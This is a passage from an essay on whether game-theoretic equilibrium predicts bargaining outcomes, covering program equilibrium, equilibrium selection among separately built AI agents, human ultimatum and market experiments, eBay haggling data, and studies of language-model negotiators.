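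Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) calculated in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit* that every division of $50,000 is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if the smallest unit is a cent, interest is 10 percent a year and a round takes one minute. If a round takes one second, which is easily achievable for software agents, the same is true of sums up to about $3 million.

Binmore and colleagues defended the original result by arguing that players usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in their own patience. That is plausible for people, but less so for a program that can compute the loss from a one-second delay to ten decimal places. Van Damme and colleagues thought a model should account for both a cent and a minute's interest, or for neither, and presumed that neither would affect how people actually bargain.

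Many equilibria can also arise when players can do more than make offers. In Busch and Wen's (1995) *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players keep interacting while they disagree, as rival companies would. If they are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, some with long delays, even though both players are rational and fully informed. Binmore and colleagues describe a model in which a player can walk out right after the other side refuses its offer. This lets the player present an offer as final, and the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others.

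### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued that people settle on the equilibrium that stands out to both of them, which he called a focal point. For two New Yorkers who had to meet but hadn't agreed on a place, Grand Central Station was a focal point. When people divide money, an even split often stands out. But the payoffs don't show what will stand out, so a forecaster who relies on focal points has to study what the agents have learned.

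Symmetry can help players choose an equilibrium. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, which gives the players a natural candidate. In the 40/60 game, though, this is the mixed equilibrium, which is worse for both sides than a coin toss over who gets 60. If the game is asymmetric, there may be no obvious candidate.

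### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, software agents could read each other's code, which might seem to solve the problem of multiple equilibria. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

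The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. In the ordinary game, both take the $1. Now suppose each player instead submits a program that gives the $3 if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise takes the $1. Each player then gets $3. A player who submits a different program gets at most $1, because the other player's program will take the $1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

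But Tennenholtz's main theorem shows that many other outcomes become equilibria too. It is called a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games that theorists knew before anyone published them. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state the theorem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by some choice of strategies and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when the others do their best to hold it down.

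In the 40/60 game this floor is 40, since the worst B can do to A is to ask for 60. If both agents submit a program that asks for 40 when the other program is identical and for 60 otherwise, each gets 40 and 20 goes unclaimed. Neither can gain by switching, because any other program faces a demand of 60 and gets at most 40. So 40–40 is a program equilibrium, although it was not an equilibrium of the original game. When any demand from 0 to 100 is possible, the floor falls to zero. Two programs that each ask for 10 when the other is identical, and for 100 otherwise, then form an equilibrium in which 80 goes unclaimed.

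*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which neither player randomizes is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, because a player may always submit a program that ignores the other one. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and A and B can still end up at 60–40 or 40–60. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated a population in which successful programs become more common, and found more cooperation when programs could learn more about each other. But both players in their Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so we can't use the result to predict whether A or B will get the 60.

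Programs that look for exact copies are also fragile. In Filan's interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld notes that cooperation breaks if one program contains an extra space, or if it says "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of the equivalent rule above. Two developers would have to agree on the text beforehand, which in a bargain means agreeing on who gets what.

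Researchers have designed more robust programs. Some cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, though Cooper and colleagues warn that such proofs may be impossible when the other program is a large neural network. Others simulate the other program and respond to what it does, with a small chance that they cooperate without simulating, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever. Cooper and colleagues show that if simulating programs can draw on the same random numbers, they can reach nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without shared random numbers they can't reach all of those outcomes, but they still have a wide range of equilibria, so making the programs more robust doesn't settle which deal they will make.

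Even a forecaster who has the code for both programs may struggle to predict what they will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) presents pairs of programs that one would expect to defect against each other but that in fact cooperate, and lists ten open problems. One of the programs defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. Against a copy of itself, it seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate, but it finds one and cooperates if it can search for long enough proofs.

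### Clifton's two selection problems

Real AI developers may have to choose their agents without agreeing on anything in advance. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats this choice as a game in which each developer's move is the agent it deploys. Clifton would like to guarantee that the agents reach a result that is good by some agreed standard, and that no developer could gain by deploying a different agent, given what the others deploy. The second condition means that the developers' choices form a Nash equilibrium, which would make their arrangement self-enforcing.

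A repeated game can have many equilibria, which creates the equilibrium selection problem. Clifton illustrates it with a lopsided version of Chicken that two agents play repeatedly. If they take turns giving way, the first agent's payoff averages 1.75 and the second's 0.5. If the first gives way twelve times for every seven times the second does, each averages about 0.9. The second might demand more than that, on the grounds that it can hurt the first more than the first can hurt it. Each arrangement can be an equilibrium if the agents punish departures from it. But if one developer builds an agent to take turns and the other builds one to equalize payoffs, each agent may treat the other as cheating.

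The prior selection problem arises when agents have private information. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium normally assumes a common prior, but separately built agents may start with different probabilities. In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another, and the target isn't sure whether the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. It should give in if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 20 percent. If the threatener puts that chance at 30 percent and assumes that the target does too, it will commit. If the target actually puts it at 10 percent, it will refuse, and the threatener will carry out the threat. If the threatener had shared the target's prior, it would have foreseen the refusal and not made the threat.

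Clifton suggests that developers could agree on a bargaining procedure for the highest-stakes encounters and on a standard for turning shared data into probabilities. Asking the agents to report their probabilities wouldn't be enough, because the target would gain by understating how seriously it takes the threat.

In the comments on the post, a reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* objected to this framing. The reviewer saw the basic difficulty as choosing what to do when the best choice depends on who your partner is and you may not know. In the reviewer's view, equilibria and priors are a special case of this problem, and focusing on them encourages solutions that work only for ideal agents. The reviewer added that developers who could coordinate completely might as well build a single agent. Another commenter replied that there are reasons to want many agents, such as avoiding a single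 point of failure or too much concentrated power. Developers might also be able to agree on some things in advance without covering every situation their agents will meet.

The reviewer also doubted that two agents could both have well-defined beliefs about each other, since A's beliefs about B would have to include B's beliefs about A, and so on. Michael Dennis, who worked on the 2022 research on surprising programs, pointed out that game theorists avoid this regress by assuming a common prior. Clifton agreed, and added that someone then has to choose the prior.

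Clifton's main reply was that no strategy is optimal regardless of what the other players do, so something has to select among the equilibria. Two agents can each play an equilibrium strategy correctly and still fail because their strategies belong to different equilibria. For forecasting, I see no conflict between this and the reviewer's point, since both imply that predicting the bargain requires knowing about the particular agents.

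### Agents trained with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested whether separately trained agents have this problem. One of their games, which the agents play repeatedly, has the following payoffs.

| | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both B–B and S–S are equilibria, and a different principle supports each. B–B gives the highest total payoff, while S–S gives the worse-off agent the highest payoff. Tossing a coin between them maximizes the product of the agents' average payoffs (3 × 1.5), which is the criterion used in the Nash bargaining solution. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers train their agents to follow different principles of this kind.

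The researchers used two learning methods. In the first, the agents are given no explicit principle, and each takes into account how its own behavior affects the other's learning. In the second, the researchers choose a principle, and the agent learns to cooperate according to it and to punish a partner that doesn't. They then compared pairs that had trained together with pairs whose agents came from separate training runs. A score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed, and 1 meant that the pair had done as well as possible by at least one of the principles.

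In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and another game, each with a single obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated with each other. In the game above, agents trained by the method with no explicit principle settled on B–B in some runs and S–S in others. Each agent did well with its training partner, but agents from different runs often failed when paired. Since the game and the learning method were the same, the equilibrium an agent learned depended only on chance differences between training runs.

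The clearest numbers come from a more complicated game in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They can take some coins only together. Always doing so maximizes the total score but favors one agent. Under a principle that penalizes inequality, the other agent sometimes takes a coin for itself. The table gives the scores for agents trained to maximize the total, trained to penalize inequality, or able to switch between the two principles, with one role in the rows and the other in the columns.

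| | Highest total | Less inequality | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same principle scored 0.82 or 0.95. When their principles differed, they scored 0.12 with one assignment of principles to roles and 0.92 with the reverse. The principles probably clash only when each agent has the one that favors its own role. Stastny and colleagues also saw agents mistake a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punish it.

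The agents were small, specialized networks, not language models, and each knew the other's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues also discarded some runs, including runs of the simpler game in which agents trained to maximize the total payoff learned the more equal outcome instead. The results therefore show what can happen when agents follow different principles, but not how often separately trained agents would end up doing so.

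Making one agent flexible, so that it could switch principles, raised the score of the pair that had scored 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a flexible agent ends up following the principle of a stubborn partner. Stastny and colleagues argue that beyond a certain point, an agent can cooperate with more kinds of partner only if it stops playing an equilibrium strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation. A developer who expects the other side to be flexible therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, and if both developers reason this way, their agents will clash.

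## How far do people depart from equilibrium when they bargain?

The ultimatum game is one of the easiest tests equilibrium could face. Both players know the sum being divided, neither has to look more than one move ahead, and subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts a single outcome, in which the responder gets the smallest possible amount.

### Ultimatum games

The first study of the ultimatum game, *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), had 21 proposers each divide a sum of between 4 and 10 German marks with a responder. Falk gives the results in the lecture notes *Bargaining experiments*. Proposers offered 37 percent on average, and seven of them offered half. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

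The rejections are harder to reconcile with equilibrium than the generous offers. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any split can be a Nash equilibrium outcome. But in all these equilibria, the responder accepts the offer the proposer actually makes if it is worth anything. One of Güth's responders turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Responders already know the offer when they decide, so one who cares only about money can't justify that refusal by any belief about the proposer.

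Later experiments had similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. The median sum was only $10, but raising the stakes had little effect on offers. The estimated offer fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest stake in the data and the largest, which was 17.6 percent of a year's GDP per person. Responders, however, rejected offers less often when more money was at stake.

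Offers vary more from place to place. Falk lists results from a team of anthropologists and economists who studied small-scale societies. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26 percent on average and rejected one of 21 offers, while the Au of Papua New Guinea offered 43 percent and rejected eight of 30. The highest average was 58 percent, among the Lamalera, and no average was close to the smallest possible amount.

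Practice doesn't reliably move people toward the predicted split either. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that experienced players offer somewhat less, but Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which people played 100 rounds with changing partners and quickly settled on equal shares. Güth and Kocher also report that responders in repeated games become less willing to accept low offers as they gain experience.

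Most proposers, however, come fairly close to making the offer that earns them the most, given the responders they actually face. Güth and Kocher report that, given how often real responders refuse low offers, a proposer earns the most by offering 40 or 50 percent. Proposers also become much less generous when responders can't reduce their earnings. In a variant called the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps its share. Falk reports that in one experiment with this game, every offer in the last five rounds was the equilibrium offer. The equilibrium forecast therefore goes wrong because responders don't behave as it assumes.

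### Alternating offers

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton suspected that the ultimatum game was a special case, and in 1985 they tested a game with two rounds. Player 1 proposed a split of 100 pence. If player 2 refused, the sum shrank to 25 pence and player 2 proposed how to split that. Since player 2 could expect to keep nearly all of the 25 pence, player 1 should have offered about 25 at the start. First-time proposers most often offered 50, and responders rejected 15 percent of offers. When the experimenters then asked the responders to act as proposers in a second game, the most common offer was 25, as the theory predicts.

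Falk mentions three problems with this success. The instructions told players, in capital letters, that they would be doing the experimenters a favor by maximizing their winnings. A 75–25 split is less lopsided than the 99–1 split predicted for an ultimatum, so players may have found it easier to accept. The swap of roles also made the game fairer, since players who had been responders got a turn as proposer.

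Güth and Reinhard Tietz suspected that the moderate split explained the result, so they tried more extreme versions of the game. After a refusal, the sum shrank to a tenth in one version and nine tenths in the other, so player 1 should have offered 10 percent in the first and 90 percent in the second. The average offers were 24 and 30 percent. They rose to 33 and 41 percent after the players had swapped roles and met new opponents. Experience thus moved offers toward an even split in both versions, though in the first this took them further from the prediction. Güth and Tietz concluded that the theoretical solution had "nearly no predictive power".

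In 1989 Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth gave the two players separate discount factors, which let them test the reasoning behind the equilibrium prediction. With $30 to divide and two rounds to bargain, player 1's opening offer should depend only on player 2's discount factor, because player 1 has to offer what $30 in the next round is worth to player 2 now. When both factors were 0.4, offers converged to the predicted $12. When Ochs and Roth raised player 1's factor to 0.6, the prediction was still $12, but offers were statistically indistinguishable from $15. Simple intuition about bargaining power doesn't explain the change either, since it would suggest that a more patient player 1 offers less.

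Responders in these games also turned down money they couldn't get back. In the 760 games Ochs and Roth observed, responders refused 16 percent of first offers, and in 81 percent of those cases they then asked for less than they had just refused. With a discount factor of 0.4, for example, a player who refuses $10 and then proposes an even split is asking for $15, which by then is worth only $6.

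### When a payoff that shouldn't matter changes behavior

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, studied games that people played only once. For each kind of game, they found that equilibrium predicted behavior well with one set of payoffs but failed badly with another.

One of these games is a version of matching pennies. If the players choose top and left or bottom and right, the row player gets 80 cents and the column player gets 40. Otherwise, the payoffs are swapped. In equilibrium, each player picks each option half the time, and people did almost exactly that. Goeree and Holt then changed only what the row player gets for top and left.

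| Row player's payoff for top and left | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The prediction for the row player doesn't change because the row player's probabilities only have to keep the column player indifferent, and the column player's payoffs are the same as before. Real row players pursued the large prize and avoided the small one. Column players seem to have expected this, and came close to the equilibrium prediction for their role.

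The 40/60 game has the same feature. Suppose A's reward for being the only one to ask for 60 rises from 60 to 90, and nothing else changes. In the mixed equilibrium, A still asks for 60 a third of the time, while B's rate rises from one third to five ninths. If people play this game as they play matching pennies, A's rate will rise instead.

In another of the games, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both are paid the lower claim, and the player who made the higher claim also pays a penalty to the other. If one player claims 300, the other does best by claiming 299 and collecting the penalty. The same reasoning applies to 299, and so on down, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether the penalty is 5 cents or 180. With a penalty of 180, claims averaged 201 and nearly 80 percent of players chose the minimum, but with a penalty of 5, claims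 averaged 280.

Goeree and Holt also had people bargain over $5 in two rounds. When a refusal shrank the sum to $2, the first player's equilibrium demand was $3, and the average demand was $2.83. When a refusal shrank it to 50 cents, the equilibrium demand was $4.50, but the average was $3.38. This supports Güth and Tietz's explanation of the 1985 result, that equilibrium is accurate when it predicts a nearly even split.

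We can't use these pairs to estimate how often equilibrium fails, because Goeree and Holt chose the payoffs to produce one success and one failure in each pair. The pairs do show that an accurate equilibrium prediction for one version of a game is weak evidence that the prediction for another version will be equally accurate.

### Where equilibrium predicts well

Equilibrium predicts behavior much better in markets than in bargaining. For *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran an ultimatum game and a market game in each city. In the market game, several proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the best offer. Proposers whose offers weren't accepted got nothing. In equilibrium, the proposers bid against each other until the responder gets almost everything. To make the cities comparable,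 the researchers used the same experimenters, checked the translations of the instructions and set stakes with similar purchasing power.

Offers in the market game converged to equilibrium in all four cities. In the ultimatum game, the most common first-round offer was half the sum in every city. By the tenth round it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but had fallen to 40 percent in Jerusalem and 40 to 45 percent in Tokyo. Responders in Jerusalem were the most willing to accept any given offer up to 60 percent, so proposers there seem to have learned what local responders would take.

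In a related experiment by Vesna Prasnikar and Roth, competition quickly pushed offers to equilibrium. Nine proposers competed to divide $10 with one responder. The average offer was $8.90 at the start, and offers soon rose to the equilibrium level of $9.95 or more. A proposer in this game doesn't need to know much about anyone else, because if even one rival will bid high, a fair-minded proposer who holds back loses the deal without making the result more equal. In an ultimatum game, by contrast, a single responder who dislikes the terms can block them.

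Equilibrium can also predict behavior well without competition, even when the predicted outcome is very unequal. In the best-shot game, player 1 decides how much to contribute to a shared project, and player 2 sees the amount before choosing their own contribution. Only the larger contribution counts, so the smaller one is wasted. The subgame-perfect prediction is that player 1 contributes nothing and player 2 pays for the whole project, which leaves player 1 with $3.70 and player 2 with $0.42. Player 2 could reduce both earnings to zero by also contributing nothing, giving up only 42 cents, much like someone rejecting a 90–10 split. Yet Prasnikar and Roth found that play converged to the prediction, even when both players knew each other's payoffs.

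### Haggling on eBay

Laboratory players are usually students bargaining over small sums from an experimenter, whereas eBay traders bargain over their own money and goods. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied more than 25 million eBay listings in which a buyer responded to the seller's posted price with an offer. The two sides then took turns, with up to three offers each, and each offer expired after 48 hours. These rules are close to those of Rubinstein's model.

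About a third of these negotiations ended in immediate agreement, which is what models predict when both sides know everything. Bargaining power also had the expected effects. Backus and colleagues treated a buyer's choice of slower shipping as a sign of patience, and found that more patient buyers tended to get lower prices. Buyers with more bargaining experience also paid less, and experienced sellers got higher prices.

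Most of the other negotiations ended late or without a deal. Private information can explain this, as in the example of the laptop seller who didn't know the buyer's limit. But researchers can't see the traders' reservation values, so they can't easily tell whether a failed negotiation could have produced a deal that benefited both sides. This makes private-information models hard to refute with such data.

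Backus and colleagues also found patterns that existing models don't explain well. Traders moved toward each other gradually, and when one side made a concession, the other tended to respond with one. They also liked to split the difference. If a seller is asking 100 and a buyer has offered 60, the buyer's next offer is often 80. Such offers are more likely to be accepted than some offers that would give the accepting side more money.

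Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found that bargainers tend to split the difference in seven settings, including auto rickshaw rides, insurance claims and trade tariffs. They proved that splitting the difference can be part of an equilibrium when both sides have private information. But the same game has many other equilibria, so a forecaster would have had little reason to expect this one before seeing the data.

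Communication also affects how often bargaining fails. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users attach a message to an offer. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) estimate that messaging reduced failed negotiations by 14 percent among the traders who used it. People started writing messages immediately, but the benefit took longer to appear, apparently because frequent traders had to learn what to write.

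### Did the experimenters get the payoffs wrong?

Defenders of equilibrium have a good reply to the ultimatum results. The experimenters assumed that players value only their own earnings, but payoffs don't have to be amounts of money. If a responder would rather have nothing than accept an insulting split, refusing is a best reply and the theory hasn't failed.

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for such preferences. If player 1 gets x₁ in money and player 2 gets x₂, player 1's payoff is

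U₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The number α measures how much player 1 dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no larger than α.

If a responder with α = 0.5 accepts an offer of 20 out of 100, it ends up 60 behind the proposer, and its payoff is 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. Refusing gives both players nothing, for a payoff of 0, so the responder refuses. At an offer of 25 the gap is 50 and the payoff is exactly 0, so this responder will accept anything above 25. With α = 1 the threshold is 33.3. It stays below 50 however large α is, which fits the fact that people almost always accept an even split.

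The formula also explains why selfish proposers make decent offers. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that 30 percent of people have an α of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. A proposer who doesn't know which kind of responder it faces then has these options, if we assume that responders accept when indifferent:

| Offer out of 100 | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average earnings |
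|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30 |
| 25 | 60% | 45 |
| 33.3 | 90% | 60 |
| 44.4 | 100% | 55.6 |

A proposer who cares only about money should offer a third, and will be refused one time in ten. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and it is much closer to the data than an offer of one coin. The same preferences predict the lopsided result in the market game, because a proposer who dislikes having less than others has even more reason to outbid its rivals.

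This is a success for the defense, but Fehr and Schmidt chose their numbers to match ultimatum experiments, so only other games can test them. Their model predicts behavior in the best-shot game poorly. With α = 0.5, player 2's payoff from the predicted outcome is 0.42 − 0.5 × 3.28 = −1.22, and contributing any other positive amount also gives it less than 0. Player 2 should therefore contribute nothing if its α is 0.5 or higher. By Fehr and Schmidt's numbers, that describes 70 percent of people, yet real players converged to the unequal outcome.

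Armin Falk thinks responders react to the proposer's intentions. In 2003 he, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this by giving proposers only two possible offers. When a proposer kept 8 and offered 2 but could have offered 5, responders refused 44 percent of the time. When the only alternative was to keep all 10, they refused the same offer 9 percent of the time. The responder was choosing between the same amounts of money in both cases, so no formula based on the amounts alone can explain the difference. A forecaster could let payoffs depend on intentions too, but would then need to know much more about the players before making a prediction.

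Some failures have little to do with fairness. Applying Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the matching pennies game with the 320-cent prize makes the prediction worse. If the column player has α = 0.5 and β = 0, the row player should choose top only a quarter of the time, instead of half, to keep the column player indifferent. Real row players chose it 96 percent of the time.

Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues separated the effects of fairness and reasoning more directly in 2002. Their players bargained over $5, which shrank to $2.50 and then to $1.25 if they failed to agree. A player reasoning backward would offer $1.25 in the first round, but offers averaged $2.11. The researchers hid the sums behind boxes on a screen and found that players often made their first offer without looking at the later sums, which they needed to reason backward. When players knew they faced a computer programmed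 to maximize its own earnings, and so had no reason to be fair, the average offer fell to $1.84, only about a third of the way to $1.25. After a short lesson in backward reasoning, it fell to $1.22.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (1997) calculates how much money players lost by not choosing the best response to how others actually played. It leaves out losses that players couldn't have discovered from their own experience. For example, a proposer who has never made a low offer may not know how responders would react. In three experiments, which included ultimatum games and had stakes of $2 to $30, the average loss was between 3 and 64 cents per player. By this measure people are close to equilibrium, since most have little to gain by playing differently.

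Small losses don't always make behavior predictable, though. Fudenberg and Levine found that they implied a narrow range of outcomes in only one of the three experiments. In the ultimatum game, for example, nobody loses anything if the responder would refuse any offer below 50 and proposers know this and offer 50. The same is true if the responder would refuse only offers below 10 and proposers know this and offer 10. A theory that allows for small losses, or for mistakes that become rarer as they lose more money, as in quantal response models, has to allow for at least this range of outcomes.

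### From people to machines

An AI bargainer may not dislike unequal splits, and it can take the last round into account when it works through a three-round game. Johnson and colleagues' players came very close to equilibrium once they had been taught to reason backward and knew that their opponent cared only about money. If two AI systems reason backward and don't dislike unequal splits, and each knows this about the other, the ultimatum results give no reason to expect them to split the money evenly.

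But developers train language models on human writing and then to be helpful, so a model may have picked up human ideas of fairness or more generous ones. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that average offers ranged from 7.5 to 67.9 percent among six models, so human averages are a poor guide to any particular model. An AI may also be bargaining for a person who would rather lose a deal than accept bad terms, in which case a loyal agent should refuse a low offer.

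A purely selfish AI that understood human responders would offer them about 40 or 50 percent, because they would usually reject the subgame-perfect offer and leave it with nothing. The same applies when the responder is another AI that refuses low offers, whether because it prefers fair splits or because its developer told it to.

The market results probably apply to AI agents better than the bargaining results do. When nine sellers compete for one buyer, each seller, human or not, has a strong reason to undercut the others, even if it knows little about how they think. Two AI agents that can trade only with each other face no such pressure toward a particular price.

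## How close do language-model agents come to the equilibrium of a known game?

Araujo and Uhlig had six language models make offers in the ultimatum game, and the offers differed widely. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as the responder. Subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts figures close to zero in both columns.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum it would accept |
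|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came close to the prediction in both roles, and the other five models did not. Their answers don't fit an ordinary Nash equilibrium either. In such an equilibrium, the offer equals the least the responder will take, because a proposer who cares only about money has no reason to offer more. Every model offered more on average than it said it would require as a responder. The models only stated their minimums and never received an actual offer to refuse, so we can't tell how often deals would have failed.

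Araujo and Uhlig varied three things that do not change the subgame-perfect prediction: the sum at stake (from $10 to $10,000), whether the other side was a person or an AI, and whether the model was playing for itself or advising a person. In four of the models, each tenfold rise in the stake lowered the average offer by 5 to 13 percentage points. The model's role mattered most for Llama 3.3 70B, which offered another AI about 92 percent of the sum when playing for itself but about 20 percent when advising a person.

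When GPT-5 mini played for itself, it offered about 7 percent to another AI and 18 percent to a person, as a selfish player might if it knew that people refuse low offers. But when it advised one person on what to offer another, it recommended about 3.5 percent, which most people would turn down.

In one pairing, the DeepSeek model would have failed to reach a deal with a copy of itself. It advised people facing an AI to offer about 10 percent, but when it played the AI facing a person, the lowest offer it would accept averaged 13 to 27 percent, depending on the stake. So a single model, given the same rules, can produce two strategies that are not best replies to each other.

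The prompts did not tell the models to earn as much as possible, so an offer of 62 percent is not clearly a mistake. The model may have treated the other side's welfare as part of its task.

### Late but efficient deals

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave their agents an explicit payoff formula and a much harder game. A buyer can resell goods for 60 each, and a seller can make them for 30 each. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the seller considers the two equally likely. Each knows the other's discount factor. The prompts described all of this but included no instructions on how to play.

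The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, in 9,840 negotiations. In the 2,160 negotiations of the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends Bayesian Nash equilibrium to games with turns. Players must update their beliefs after each move and play best replies from that point on. In this game it predicts very quick deals, taking 1.25 rounds on average across all the conditions. If the buyer makes the first offer, the quantity it asks for reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller goes first, it proposes a contract that only a high-demand buyer will accept. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round two.

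The agents took 2.98 rounds on average and reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations. They captured 95.4 percent of the largest possible surplus before subtracting the cost of delay and 66.2 percent after, compared with a predicted 96.4 percent after delay.

A round took only seconds, so delay hurt the agents only through the discount factor in the prompt, which reduced their payoffs. An agent pursuing that payoff should still have hurried, and the agents did respond somewhat to discounting. When Liang and Xu removed it from games in which both discount factors had been 0.9, the average length rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

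The opening offers help explain the delay. Buyers who went first asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, much as the theory predicts. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units, roughly halfway between the two levels of demand. That quantity suits neither kind of buyer, and proposing it is a poor way to find out which kind the seller is facing. The agents used their own demand figures well but made much less use of what they could learn from the other side's reply.

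The equilibrium did better at predicting who would gain from a change in patience, though it exaggerated the size of the gain:

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share, predicted | Buyer's share, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

All nine models produced less extreme divisions than the equilibrium. The divisions also differed by provider, which the equilibrium can't explain because all the models faced the same payoffs. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

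These averages don't carry over directly to negotiations between different models. When Qwen3-Max played itself, the buyer got 91 percent of the surplus, which could mean that it is a strong buyer or a weak seller. In another 1,440 negotiations between the three providers' best models, it was the weakest seller, keeping 27 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, which had split the surplus almost evenly when it played itself, took 67 percent as a buyer. For any two of these models, swapping roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points.

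Liang and Xu caution that the buyer's and seller's prompts differed, so the shares partly reflect the wording. The differences between providers persisted when agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive messages can't fully explain them.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents

Researchers can't always compute an equilibrium. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which three players trade colored chips for nine turns. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone and serve as money. Each player has private values for the other colors, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. On each turn one player proposes a swap, and the other two decide whether to accept.

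The researchers could not readily calculate an equilibrium for this game. They compared the players' total gains with the most that a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve by moving chips around without leaving anyone worse off. Economists have proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee this result when values are private, so falling short of it does not by itself show that the players departed from equilibrium.

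The players were 216 people in groups of three, then separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, all starting with the same chips and values. Each Bayesian agent was a conventional program that kept a list of the values the others might have, removed those that didn't fit what the others accepted or refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

The Bayesian agents gained the most in every version of the game, reaching 74 percent of the planner's total in the simplest one. GPT-4o did about as well as people, who did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. But people tended to propose swapping similar numbers of chips, while both language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. The other players seldom refused these proposals. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than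 they offered, and the other players often refused.

The Bayesian agents did well because they had a good model of the particular opponents they met, so their success should not be counted as a success for equilibrium play. They assumed that others would accept any immediate gain, ignoring the possibility that a player might hold out for a better offer later. This assumption was probably close to the truth in groups made up only of Bayesian agents. Qian and colleagues did not put them in groups with people, who might have resented their demands and refused more of them.

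### Which way do the deviations run?

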